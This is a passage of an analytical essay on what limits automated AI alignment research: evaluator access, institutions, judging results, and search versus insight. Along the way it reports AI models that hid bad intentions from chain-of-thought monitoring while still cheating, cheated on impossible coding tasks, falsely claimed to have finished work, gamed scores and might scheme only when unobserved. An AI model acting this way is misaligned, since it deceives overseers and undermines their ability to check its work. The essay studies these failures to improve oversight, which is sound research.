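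| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, including during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research will still have much more time than outsiders had before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days. It can also say publicly what it could not check, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

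The assessors still have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. METR's own standard, quoted in Mother Jones, is access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

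So far, the pledges have given a handful of organizations more access for specific assessments, but they have not helped university groups that want to train an internal checkpoint or compare several from the same run. Transluce's six-week pilot, announced on November 13, cannot finish before late December, so it is too early to judge what the chosen organizations will learn.

### The argument that institutions are the main limit

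*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that delays of this general kind matter more than the capability of AI researchers. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research, that AI capability limits productivity and that productivity will therefore rise along with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters conclude from that claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues instead that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful automation depends on building institutional capacity.

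OpenAI signed its agreements 65 days after Altman made his pledge on September 12, a delay that would use up 18% to 36% of the critical period. If Apollo Research's pilot started on the day it was announced, it would end about six months after the pledge, by which time the shorter version of the period would be over. Faster agents could have drafted the contracts sooner, but the organizations would still have had to agree on what OpenAI would reveal.

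Research norms can also slow progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that mainstream AI research concentrates on average performance, does little independent verification, and offers little reward for negative results. Alignment research needs evidence about worst cases, and it needs other teams to try to break each claim. Under the existing norms, a laboratory with many more agents could produce many papers showing better average scores while nobody looks for the rare failure that matters most.

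Outside evaluation also needs money and employees willing to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay evaluators and how they can support themselves. It also reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the firings may make employees more reluctant to speak to evaluators.

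Still, institutions are probably not the main limit on every agenda. Chen and colleagues needed a program to supply money and processors for their experiments on small open models, but they didn't need a new regulator or months of negotiation. ELK would remain unsolved even if every company gave outside researchers access to its models. The argument that institutions are the main limit is strongest for research that needs a company to share a model, run an expensive test or act on the result.

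Institutions are also difficult to compare with the other inputs because they decide who gets those inputs. If asked what it lacked, OpenAI's superalignment team might well have said compute. But giving OpenAI ten percent more processors would not have helped the team if the company had assigned them all elsewhere.

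## Is judging the results the scarcest input?

A safety team could have enough staff, processors, ideas and access to models, and still not know which of its results to trust. Some researchers think this is the main limit on alignment research, or soon will be, because agents can produce results much faster than people can check them. Wen and colleagues, whose agents did so well at weak-to-strong training, already see the main bottleneck moving to the design of evaluations.

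Automating alignment research depends heavily on evaluation, as Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If people can tell good research from bad, they can train agents on that judgment, or at least keep adjusting the agents until the work improves. If they can't, the agents may learn to exploit the evaluators' biases or cheat the test, or the evaluators may not know what to make of the work.

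### Three grades of research

Carlsmith sorts research into three grades by how people check it. The easiest to check is research that tries to improve a number. In alignment, that number might be the rate at which a model flatters its users, or the performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong training. People still have to choose the number, but after that anyone can see whether it improved.

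In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers judge work by asking whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. No single number is enough to show that the work is good. His examples include Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized a model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The model learned to hide the intentions and kept cheating. A sceptic can repeat the experiment with a different penalty or model. Carlsmith considers alignment an unusually well-equipped experimental science, because researchers can observe and alter a model's internals and get results at computer speed.

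Carlsmith puts ELK in the third grade, conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. Readers could look for gaps in Christiano and colleagues' reasoning about the direct translator and the human simulator, but they had no experiment to test whether this was the right problem to work on. Overall strategies and safety cases also belong in this grade. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record with this kind of research, since disagreements in philosophy, politics and futurism tend to persist. Alignment researchers also disagree about which work in their field is good, so it is unclear whose judgment an agent should learn to match.

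How researchers judge work on a topic can change. They could once only argue about deceptive alignment, but as models became more capable, they found ways to test some of the hypotheses about it.

### Making conceptual research safe to automate

Carlsmith proposes automating measurable and experimental research first, then using a great deal of it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. Agents would take over conceptual research once those methods let people check it well enough. To explain why this need not be circular, he compares it with physics: people could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as the top human experts requires no major advance that people can check only by thinking.

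People can judge research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider the reputations of the professors and the peer review behind it. Carlsmith thinks agents could run experiments to improve both kinds of judgment.

A laboratory could test ways of judging the work itself by keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then asking physicists from other specialties to reproduce them with the model's help. If the physicists succeeded with debate and failed without it, debate would have helped them judge research that they couldn't judge alone. For philosophy, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and see whether a method helps readers find them. For forecasting, they could test a method on events that happened after the training data ended.

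Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. The results would be evidence about how well the model will do on problems too hard for people to check.

Carlsmith sees limits to both approaches. He suspects that a large team of ordinary online workers could not evaluate new string theory even if AI systems debated it for them. Evidence about the process is also unreliable if a model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal), because it could behave well whenever people are watching.

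The plan is weakest where it moves from questions with known answers to questions without them. Someone who plants a mistake in a philosophical argument knows where it is, but the mistakes that matter most in alignment may be ones nobody has thought of. Someone must also decide when the agents are safe enough to start conceptual research, and Carlsmith accepts that this decision is itself partly conceptual.

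### From proxies to a safety assessment

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of UK AISI examine decisions of that kind. They consider a plan in which people first confirm that the current agents are not scheming, then use them to help align the next generation, which helps to align the one after that. At each step, the laboratory needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming.

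Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research could fail while everyone believes it has succeeded. The plan could also fail because agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation and everyone knows it, but they set those possibilities aside.

People who consider judgment the scarcest input argue that nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it takes it. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, the behavior of model organisms, or a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer from each proxy about the model in real use.

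Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy when nobody can write down exact criteria for it. People still do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognizing a bus in a photograph. In a hard-to-supervise task, human judgment is systematically wrong, so asking more people who share the same bias would not correct the error.

Most sciences get past such mistakes by trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led the field to abandon it. A note for UK AISI's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and adjust. Carlsmith similarly argues that a team may release a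 dangerous model if it misjudges a safety case, whereas a mistake in capabilities work may mean losing a training run and starting again.

### Five studies that share an assumption

Suppose five studies each look for signs that a new model is scheming. Each has a 10% chance of missing the problem if it exists, and the laboratory will release the model only if all five find nothing. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all five miss a scheming model is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance is one in ten. The combined risk is then 10,000 times higher, even though each study still has a 10% chance of missing the problem.

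This greatly changes the safety assessment. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and the studies produce no false positives. After five independent studies find nothing, that person should put the probability of scheming at about 0.001%. If the studies share the assumption, the probability should be about 9%.

Even a fairly safe shared assumption can account for most of the risk. Suppose the assumption has a 2% chance of being false, each study has a 10% chance of error overall, and the remaining errors are independent. The chance that all five studies miss is just over 2%. Running 50 such studies would still leave it at about 2%, so agents that can easily produce more studies of the same kind would add almost nothing. One good test of the assumption would reduce the risk more than the extra 45 studies.

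The difficulty is knowing which assumptions the studies share. Two papers' use of the same interpretability technique is easy to see, but Bowkis and colleagues expect other connections to go unnoticed. For example, agents built on the same model share weights and training data, and their human reviewers share biases. A laboratory could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but then the assessment would depend heavily on the agent's choice. Existing oversight methods don't solve the problem either. Debate, one such method, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors are related.

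In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter compares this with the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts estimated how likely different loans were to default together, using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable given that data, but the combined position was disastrous once prices fell. The commenter doubts that a better way of combining the evidence would have helped, because all of it rested on the same faulty assumptions.

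### Whether AI errors are harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these problems too, but they expect AI errors to be harder to find. Agents may produce more work than reviewers can read properly, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. They may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

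Their most important reason is that developers train agents on human approval. This training removes the errors that people notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones that people miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a body of work, 90 obvious and 10 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82 in total. If training on the reviewers' feedback removes errors at those same rates, the agent will then make nine errors of each kind. Reviewers will catch half of these 18 errors, down from 82% before the training.

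Review now catches only half the errors instead of 82%, but the finished work is more accurate than before. A higher share of subtle errors is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful if reviewers relax because they find so few mistakes, or if the agent learns to disguise errors instead of avoiding them. If 20 of the obvious errors that training removed had become subtle ones, 27 errors would get through, more than before training. The experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that disguised errors are a real danger, since their penalty hid the model's intentions without stopping the cheating.

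Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests of models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents can produce misleading work, but the testers caught it. Bowkis and colleagues offer plausible reasons, but no direct measurements, for the claim that AI errors will get past reviewers more often than human ones.

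Checking is also hard because even routine work contains small judgments. An agent doing red teaming has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to interpret what the model does and how to report it. Pfau argues in a reply to Leike, reproduced in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, that errors in such judgments occur throughout the research process, so people can't isolate them. But many of these judgments probably matter little, and reviewers could concentrate on those that would change a conclusion.

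### Replies to the argument

One LessWrong commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expects poor evidence to be a bigger problem than false confidence. The commenter thinks people will know that some AI-generated research is bad but not which, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, if an agent and a person needed the same number of hours per paper, the saving from using the agent would be cancelled if readers gave its paper a thirty-seventh of the weight.

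This kind of caution would probably prevent some bad decisions, but it doesn't account for assumptions the studies share. If a reader doubled the error rate of each of the five studies to 20% but still treated them as independent, they would estimate a 0.032% chance that all five miss. The true chance in the example was 10%. A cautious reader also has to ask what the studies have in common.

A more hopeful reply is that labor can improve evaluation itself. Carlsmith's plan relies on this, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest several projects that could help. In one, an agent hides errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with help from other agents. Another uses problems that specialists can judge but outsiders can't, so researchers can measure how much an oversight method helps the outsiders. They also suggest training agents to condense a large body of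 research into a few highly informative new results, which would leave people with less to read and combine. Most of these projects require many hours of skilled work, and agents could probably do much of it.

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion has been building an interface for people who supervise many research agents. It shows each project's hypothesis and planned deliverables, lets anyone rerun the experiments with one click, and highlights assumptions and datasets that several projects share. The commenter has not yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working. A third commenter, who works on verifying robots and other physical AI systems, says engineers in that field can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered. Such measurements would help show whether a model has behaved well across many situations but, as the commenter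 acknowledges, not whether a proxy has anything to do with alignment.

Many useful results don't require such difficult judgments. The failures in Anthropic's August experiments already had benchmarks, and Anthropic contrasts them with hard-to-supervise problems such as ELK. A method that makes a model harder to jailbreak is useful even if nobody knows what it implies for superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their chain of thought or take obviously deceptive actions. Their argument is strongest when a laboratory uses such results to claim that a much more capable system is safe.

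Human research has the same flaw, which can support either side. Although *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* acknowledges that nobody can safely try alignment techniques on a superintelligence, it argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields. If so, methods that help people check AI research in biology or economics should help in alignment too. But a safety assessment written entirely by people could also rest on weak proxies and a shared false assumption. Keeping agents out of the research would not make that assessment reliable, and it would leave fewer hours to test the assumption.

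### Is evaluation a sixth input?

Evaluation is better understood as a step in research than as a sixth input, because it uses the same five inputs as every other step. What is missing depends on why people can't judge a result:

| Why people can't judge the result | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has time to read it | AI-assisted code that no person reviews | Researcher hours |
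| The test needs human judges | Whether debate corrects people's false beliefs | Human data |
| The behavior is rare and slow to appear | Sabotage once in 1,000 long tasks | Compute |
| A company controls the version to be tested | The final safeguards on GPT-5.5 | Model access |
| Nobody knows what would count as evidence | Whether a model reached a good result for the wrong reasons | New ideas |

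Counting evaluation separately would count some of these inputs twice. Evaluation still deserves close attention, because cheap agents increase the number of results and candidate ideas without giving people equally good ways to judge them. An agenda that lacked people to run experiments may soon need people to check them instead. It would still be limited by labor, but of a different kind.

Evaluation requires new insight when people are testing the wrong property, as in the neurotransmitter example. The LessWrong commenter who described the 2008 crisis also cites aircraft automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers carefully verified their systems, but some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Human-factors researchers from outside the engineering teams then introduced concepts such as mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand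 what the automation is doing.

Giving the same results to more reviewers, with plenty of time, can help distinguish a shortage of hours from a shortage of insight. If they find the errors and agree on what the results mean, the agenda needed more hours of review, and agents may be able to provide some of them. If they still disagree because each has a different idea of what the test measures, more hours are unlikely to settle it. Agreement doesn't prove that the test is sound, since the reviewers may all share a mistaken assumption, as physicists who believed in the aether did. Extra reviewers would probably help with a benchmark of jailbreaks, but the lack of a good test would probably still keep them from judging a claim that a much more capable model is not scheming, which makes that part of evaluation insight-limited.

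## Can enough search replace insight?

More labor might supply an idea that an agenda lacks. Suppose the missing method for ELK, or a good definition of deceptive alignment, would fit on a single page. There are finitely many possible pages, so agents that keep writing and testing candidates will eventually produce it. If this argument works, a shortage of insight is only an extreme shortage of labor, which cheap agents could end.

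A 500-word page written with a vocabulary of 20,000 words can take about 10²¹⁵⁰ forms. That number is finite but far too large to search exhaustively, so search is practical only if agents guess far better than chance. If each independent attempt has a probability p of containing the right idea, the chance that at least one of n attempts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, so an idea that turns up once in a million attempts takes about three million attempts. At half an hour each and the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the agents would cost $6 million, which a large company could afford. An idea that turns up once in a billion attempts would cost $6 billion, and no budget is enough if p is zero.

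Someone also has to recognize the idea when it turns up. Most of the dispute about search and insight is about how large p is or how hard it is to recognize a good idea.

### Discovery as search

The view that discovery is a kind of search is much older than language models. In *Human Problem Solving*, an account of their theory as of 1970, Simon and Newell wanted psychologists to explain how people solve problems rather than enjoy the mystery. In their model, a person represents a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, then searches the states those moves can reach, often using rules of thumb to narrow the search.

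The model suits puzzles with clear rules, but it is less suited to problems that people solve in a sudden "aha!" moment. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) still discussed a formal theory of such problems as a future possibility. In *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), Ohlsson concludes that Newell and Simon's attempt to find general problem-solving strategies failed. This is reason to doubt that one search method works in every field, but agents that know a field well could still search it effectively.

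Some economists describe invention as a search through combinations. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models researchers as making new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. In the model, possible combinations soon become so plentiful that they no longer limit growth. The economist George Akerlof reportedly objected to such calculations that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream." Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by how many combinations people can turn into something usable.

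### What more attempts are worth

That remark comes from *Recipes and Economic Growth*, in which Jones (2022) treats each idea as a random draw and works out how the best of K draws improves as K grows. The rate of improvement depends on how rare exceptionally good ideas are. If their frequency falls off exponentially with quality (a thin tail), the best draw improves in proportion to the logarithm of K. If it falls off more slowly, following a Pareto distribution, the best draw improves as K^(1/β), where a larger β means that exceptional ideas are rarer.

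This is roughly how the best idea would improve, compared with the best of 100:

| Attempts | Exponential tail | Pareto tail with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 100 |

If idea quality has an exponential tail, doubling the quality of the best idea requires squaring the number of attempts. New records become rarer whatever the shape of the tail, because after K independent attempts the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K.

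Jones finds some evidence that the value of ideas in the economy has a thin-tailed distribution, meaning that exceptional ideas are relatively rare. With thin tails, steady growth requires a rising flow of valuable ideas, whereas a constant flow would be enough if exceptional ideas were more common. The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which is consistent with thin tails. But patent counts can rise for many other reasons, and ideas in alignment may not follow the same distribution.

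Chen and colleagues' searches give a small hint about alignment. On average, they reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search. About 150 independent draws would reach about 75% by that point if scores had an exponential tail, and about 50% if they had the Pareto tail in the table. The comparison is rough because the AARs learned from one another's attempts and no score could exceed 100%, but it suggests that running those searches ten times longer would have helped only a little.

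A new concept can help much more than a new attempt. In Jones's model, each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2ᴺ possible recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million, and the twenty-first adds another million. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients whose combinations researchers have evaluated. Adding one concept as an ingredient then helps as much as doubling the entire search so far, provided researchers can evaluate all the recipes it makes possible.

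### Finding ten good ideas among 10,000

Judging ideas can easily cost more than generating them. Suppose agents produce 10,000 ideas for solving a problem, of which ten are good. An automated checker passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, leaving a person to review nine good ideas and about 500 bad ones. At four hours per idea, the review takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. At $150 an hour, it costs about $300,000.

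The checker is still very useful, because reading all 10,000 ideas would take 40,000 hours. But the remaining work depends mostly on how many bad ideas get through:

| Share of bad ideas that pass | Bad ideas left | Good ideas left | Hours of human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 2,036 |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 436 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 76 |
| 0% | 0 | 9 | 36 |

With a perfect checker, nobody would have to read even the last nine to find out whether they are good. Researchers would spend the 36 hours understanding them instead.

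A larger search does not solve this problem. If the agents produce 100,000 ideas, the same checker leaves 90 good ones among about 5,100. A person with 2,000 hours would still find only about nine of them. The share of good ideas among those that pass is

g × s / (g × s + (1 − g) × f)

where g is the share of good ideas at the start, s is the share of good ideas that pass and f is the share of bad ideas that pass. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. In this example, the answer is always about 1.8%.

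*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same limit in programming. One way to improve a weak model is to let it keep trying until its code passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs also pass, and more attempts do not make that less likely, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power the model uses. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

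Better agents may help less than expected. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Suppose a new model doubles the number of good ideas to 20, but its bad ideas are twice as likely to pass. About 1,016 ideas pass the check, 18 of them good, and a person still spends about 226 hours to find each good one.

A second checker helps much more if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would then leave about eight good ideas and 25 bad ones, which would take 132 hours to read. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding AI judges with shared blind spots can even make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

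The essay *Novel Idea Generation in LLMs* argues that models are now limited by this kind of selection. It guesses that a few of every thousand ideas from a language model are good and that the model can't pick them out. Its evidence is an informal test. A model proposed three solutions to a problem such as climate change, chose the most interesting and wrote three variations of it, continuing this way for ten rounds in all. The model never arrived at a great idea. But ten rounds produce only about 30 ideas. If three in a thousand are good, 30 independent ideas would include a good one less than 10% of the time, so the model may have had no good idea to choose.

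### What an exact checker changes

Mathematics has the best checkers because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This is far more thorough than running a program on a few test cases. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows why this is valuable. Its models attempted each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times, and for many problems correct answers were rare. Taking the most common answer would miss them, but an exact checker can identify a correct answer even if it appears only once.

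*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes from this that the main difficulty is producing the right candidate when an exact test is easy to run. For other problems, including most scientific hypotheses, the main difficulty is establishing that an idea is correct, new and worth pursuing.

Even in mathematics, a checker can assess only part of a result's value. Programs that propose new inequalities can search a table of examples for exceptions, but people still decide which inequalities are interesting. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures that a database listed as open and experts reviewed the results. They counted 13 as resolved, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, which a proof checker would not have detected.

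Somebody also has to state the problem in a form the checker can handle. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), some mathematical problems can be solved by finding an object that a program can test directly, but most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Writing the statement in Lean lets a checker handle many more of these problems, if Lean's library, or a short addition to it, contains the necessary definitions.

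A search can also fail because no solution exists. An earlier collection of 50 open problems came with a program for each problem to check proposed solutions, and the collection's makers estimated that 10–40% of the problems had no solution of the kind requested. The programs could confirm a solution but couldn't show that none existed. A formal statement is better here too, because agents can try to disprove it as well as prove it.

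Alignment theory has some problems of this kind. Once ARC has stated a conjecture about neural networks precisely enough, agents can search for a proof or a counterexample, and a checker can do nearly all the work of confirming what they find. But no such checker exists for judging whether a definition of deception captures what people are worried about. The filtering example may be too optimistic for questions like this, since it assumes a person can tell good ideas from bad in four hours.

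Worst-case ELK falls between those two problems. In the game that Christiano and colleagues played, one convincing counterexample was enough to reject a proposal, so agents good at finding counterexamples could reject many bad proposals. A proposal that survived would be worth an expert's time, but the agents might just have missed a counterexample.

### When the missing concept defines the search

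Another objection is that nobody can search a space of ideas before having the concept that defines it. A chessboard puzzle illustrates this. A board with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the goal is to cover them with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighboring squares. This is impossible because the missing corners have the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each.

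Someone who searches through arrangements of dominoes will never find this argument, since color is not part of any arrangement. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. For one standard proof method, the work grows exponentially with the size of the board if the program keeps to McCarthy's formulation, but short proofs become possible if the program can add new variables. McCarthy later used the puzzle to define creativity in *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), where he calls a solution creative if it uses concepts that are absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge around it.

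A defender of search can reply that agents should search for concepts as well as moves. Color is a familiar idea, and a language model has read about many concepts that aren't mentioned in a given problem. It could try thousands of them on the chessboard. If the missing concept for an alignment problem already exists in economics or biology, a wide search might well find it.

The reply is weaker for a concept that exists nowhere yet, because p may be tiny and a near miss may look no better than any other failure. The reply also depends on how easily people can recognize the concept. Anyone who hears about the colors can confirm the argument in a minute, but people might need years to see that a new definition of agency is useful, even if an agent wrote it down on the first day.

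### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of MIRI has a different reason to doubt that more researchers can replace insight. He thinks much of alignment theory is serial work, where each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers does not shorten it. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, losing two years of time for the serial work makes success impossible, even if all 900 years of parallel work get done in exchange.

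Soares thinks research that is close to observing how current systems behave is easier to do in parallel, because many people can make observations at once. Work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds has to be done more in sequence. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, fields often start with slightly wrong concepts, and a new generation learns enough from them to see what is wrong and replace them. A field that had to replace its concepts three times could not do it in five years just by hiring more people.

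The numbers in the toy model are illustrative, and Soares's reading of history is an impression rather than a measurement. His 25 years are also years of human thought, so an AI that reasoned ten times as fast as a person could finish in two and a half if no step had to wait for an experiment. Running extra copies would not help in the same way. It is less clear whether AI could also replace a generation of researchers. A company can train a new model much faster than a generation grows up, but the model would learn from the same literature, including its wrong concepts.

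*LLM Daydreaming* takes nearly the opposite view of insight. It speculates that the brain constantly tries out pairs of memories in the background and makes a person aware of the few interesting results. Because most pairs are unrelated, the brain would have to try a great many, and the essay suggests that it does so in parallel. It proposes a similar process for language models, in which one model looks for connections between two randomly chosen concepts and a second scores them for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good connections are added to the store of concepts for later combinations. The essay's guess is that this could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

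Returning good results to the store matters because it splits a search for a complicated idea into several smaller searches. Suppose an insight combines three of 10,000 concepts. There are about 167 billion possible sets of three but only about 50 million pairs. If the second model identifies two of the insight's concepts as a promising pair, finding the third takes at most about 10,000 more attempts. The steps still have to happen in order, but agents can work in parallel within each step.

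If an idea combines three concepts and no two of them look promising without the third, the agents have to try billions of sets. *LLM Daydreaming* accepts that its method would miss such ideas and suggests that they may be too rare to matter. They could matter a great deal for Soares's argument. Agents can divide work on a theory into steps only if a half-finished version gives some sign that it is on the right track. If it does, more labor could shorten parts that Soares considers serial. A theory group could look for such signs by checking whether its earlier breakthroughs had partial results that its members recognized as progress at the time.

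### Training a model to have insights

Agents might need fewer attempts if developers trained them to have better ideas. Developers could reward a model for each conceptual advance that people could verify, which would raise p over time. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the commenter who gave the neurotransmitter example accepts that a highly capable AI rewarded this way would find whatever verifiable advances exist, but doubts that a realistic amount of training would get systems at roughly human level to do the same.

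Rewards may be too rare for a model to learn from. A model that has one good idea in a thousand gets about ten rewards in 10,000 attempts, while a model that has one in ten million will probably get none. An imperfect checker also rewards bad ideas, which make up about 98% of those that pass in the filtering example. Training on everything that passes would mainly teach the model to write bad ideas that get past the checker. The commenter expects this sort of gaming from heavy reinforcement learning, and agents tried to game their scores in both of Anthropic's studies.

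Flaws that an AI fails to report also make it hard to know whether the training has worked. One participant in the discussion suggested lower standards. It might be enough for a model to raise every consideration it already knows about, or to miss little more than human researchers do. Researchers could partly test the second standard by collecting papers whose conceptual mistakes came to light only later, giving them to a model whose training data ended before then, and comparing it with experts who don't know about the mistakes. The test would not cover mistakes that nobody has found yet.

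The commenter largely agreed with Carlsmith's reply that other fields face the same problem, and concluded that if this kind of training fails to produce good conceptual work, it will not produce very good ordinary science either. Some other method would then have to succeed first, perhaps with AI systems quite unlike today's.

Another participant pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective results such as revenue, whereas judgments about alignment depend on people who may be wrong. Carlsmith mostly accepted this difference and thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. Training for insight could therefore work well in general, and alignment research could still lag.

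### Diversity and taste

People who doubt that agents can search well often say that agents lack research taste. If taste means no more than choosing directions that turn out to work, Wen and colleagues consider it debatable whether a search needs taste or just diversity. In their weak-to-strong task, estimating how likely each label is to be correct may sound elegant, but it could do worse than training a model on its own predictions. A varied set of agents can try both methods.

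Their own observations show that variety alone is not enough. They compared agents with evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores. Evolutionary search can maintain plenty of variety, but it uses only the score, so it may abandon a whole direction when a promising method fails because of a bad setting. An agent can read the training records, correct the setting and try again. A good diagnosis makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, so the agents were doing more than drawing ideas at random.

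How far trying many different directions can replace research taste depends largely on how long each test takes. Suppose one in 50 directions works. If a test takes half an hour, the search will take about 25 hours on average, and there is little reason to pay an expert to choose which directions to try first. If each direction takes a theorist six months, the search will take about 25 years. A theorist with enough taste to raise the odds to one in five would need about two and a half years. Fifty capable agents could instead explore all 50 directions at once, but someone would have to judge 50 unfinished theories without a score to rank them.

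## What do AI results in mathematics show about producing new ideas?

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence on whether AI can produce new ideas, because mathematicians can usually say exactly what was unknown and check the answer. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. At least one had seemed to need a major new idea, so it matters for alignment whether the AI supplied such an idea or solved the problem without one.

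### A problem about points in the plane

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, but a grid does better. In a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has eight others at distance √5, 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. The count doubles because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each extra prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles it. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance equals one unit puts all these pairs one unit apart.

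Each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid soon has to be enormous. Erdős's grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs for some constant c, and the c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement has fundamentally more.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points in which at least n^(1+ε) pairs are exactly one unit apart, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter, human-checked version of the proof, with comments from each of its nine authors.

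The construction starts from Erdős's grid. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from each such pair produces the many directions. Erdős kept to this one system and used more and more primes, whereas the OpenAI model fixed the primes and used a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which the same prime splits into more and more factors. As the size of the system, called its degree, increases, so do the number of choices and the number of steps of length exactly one. The points come from the same system and form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, which the construction then projects onto the plane.

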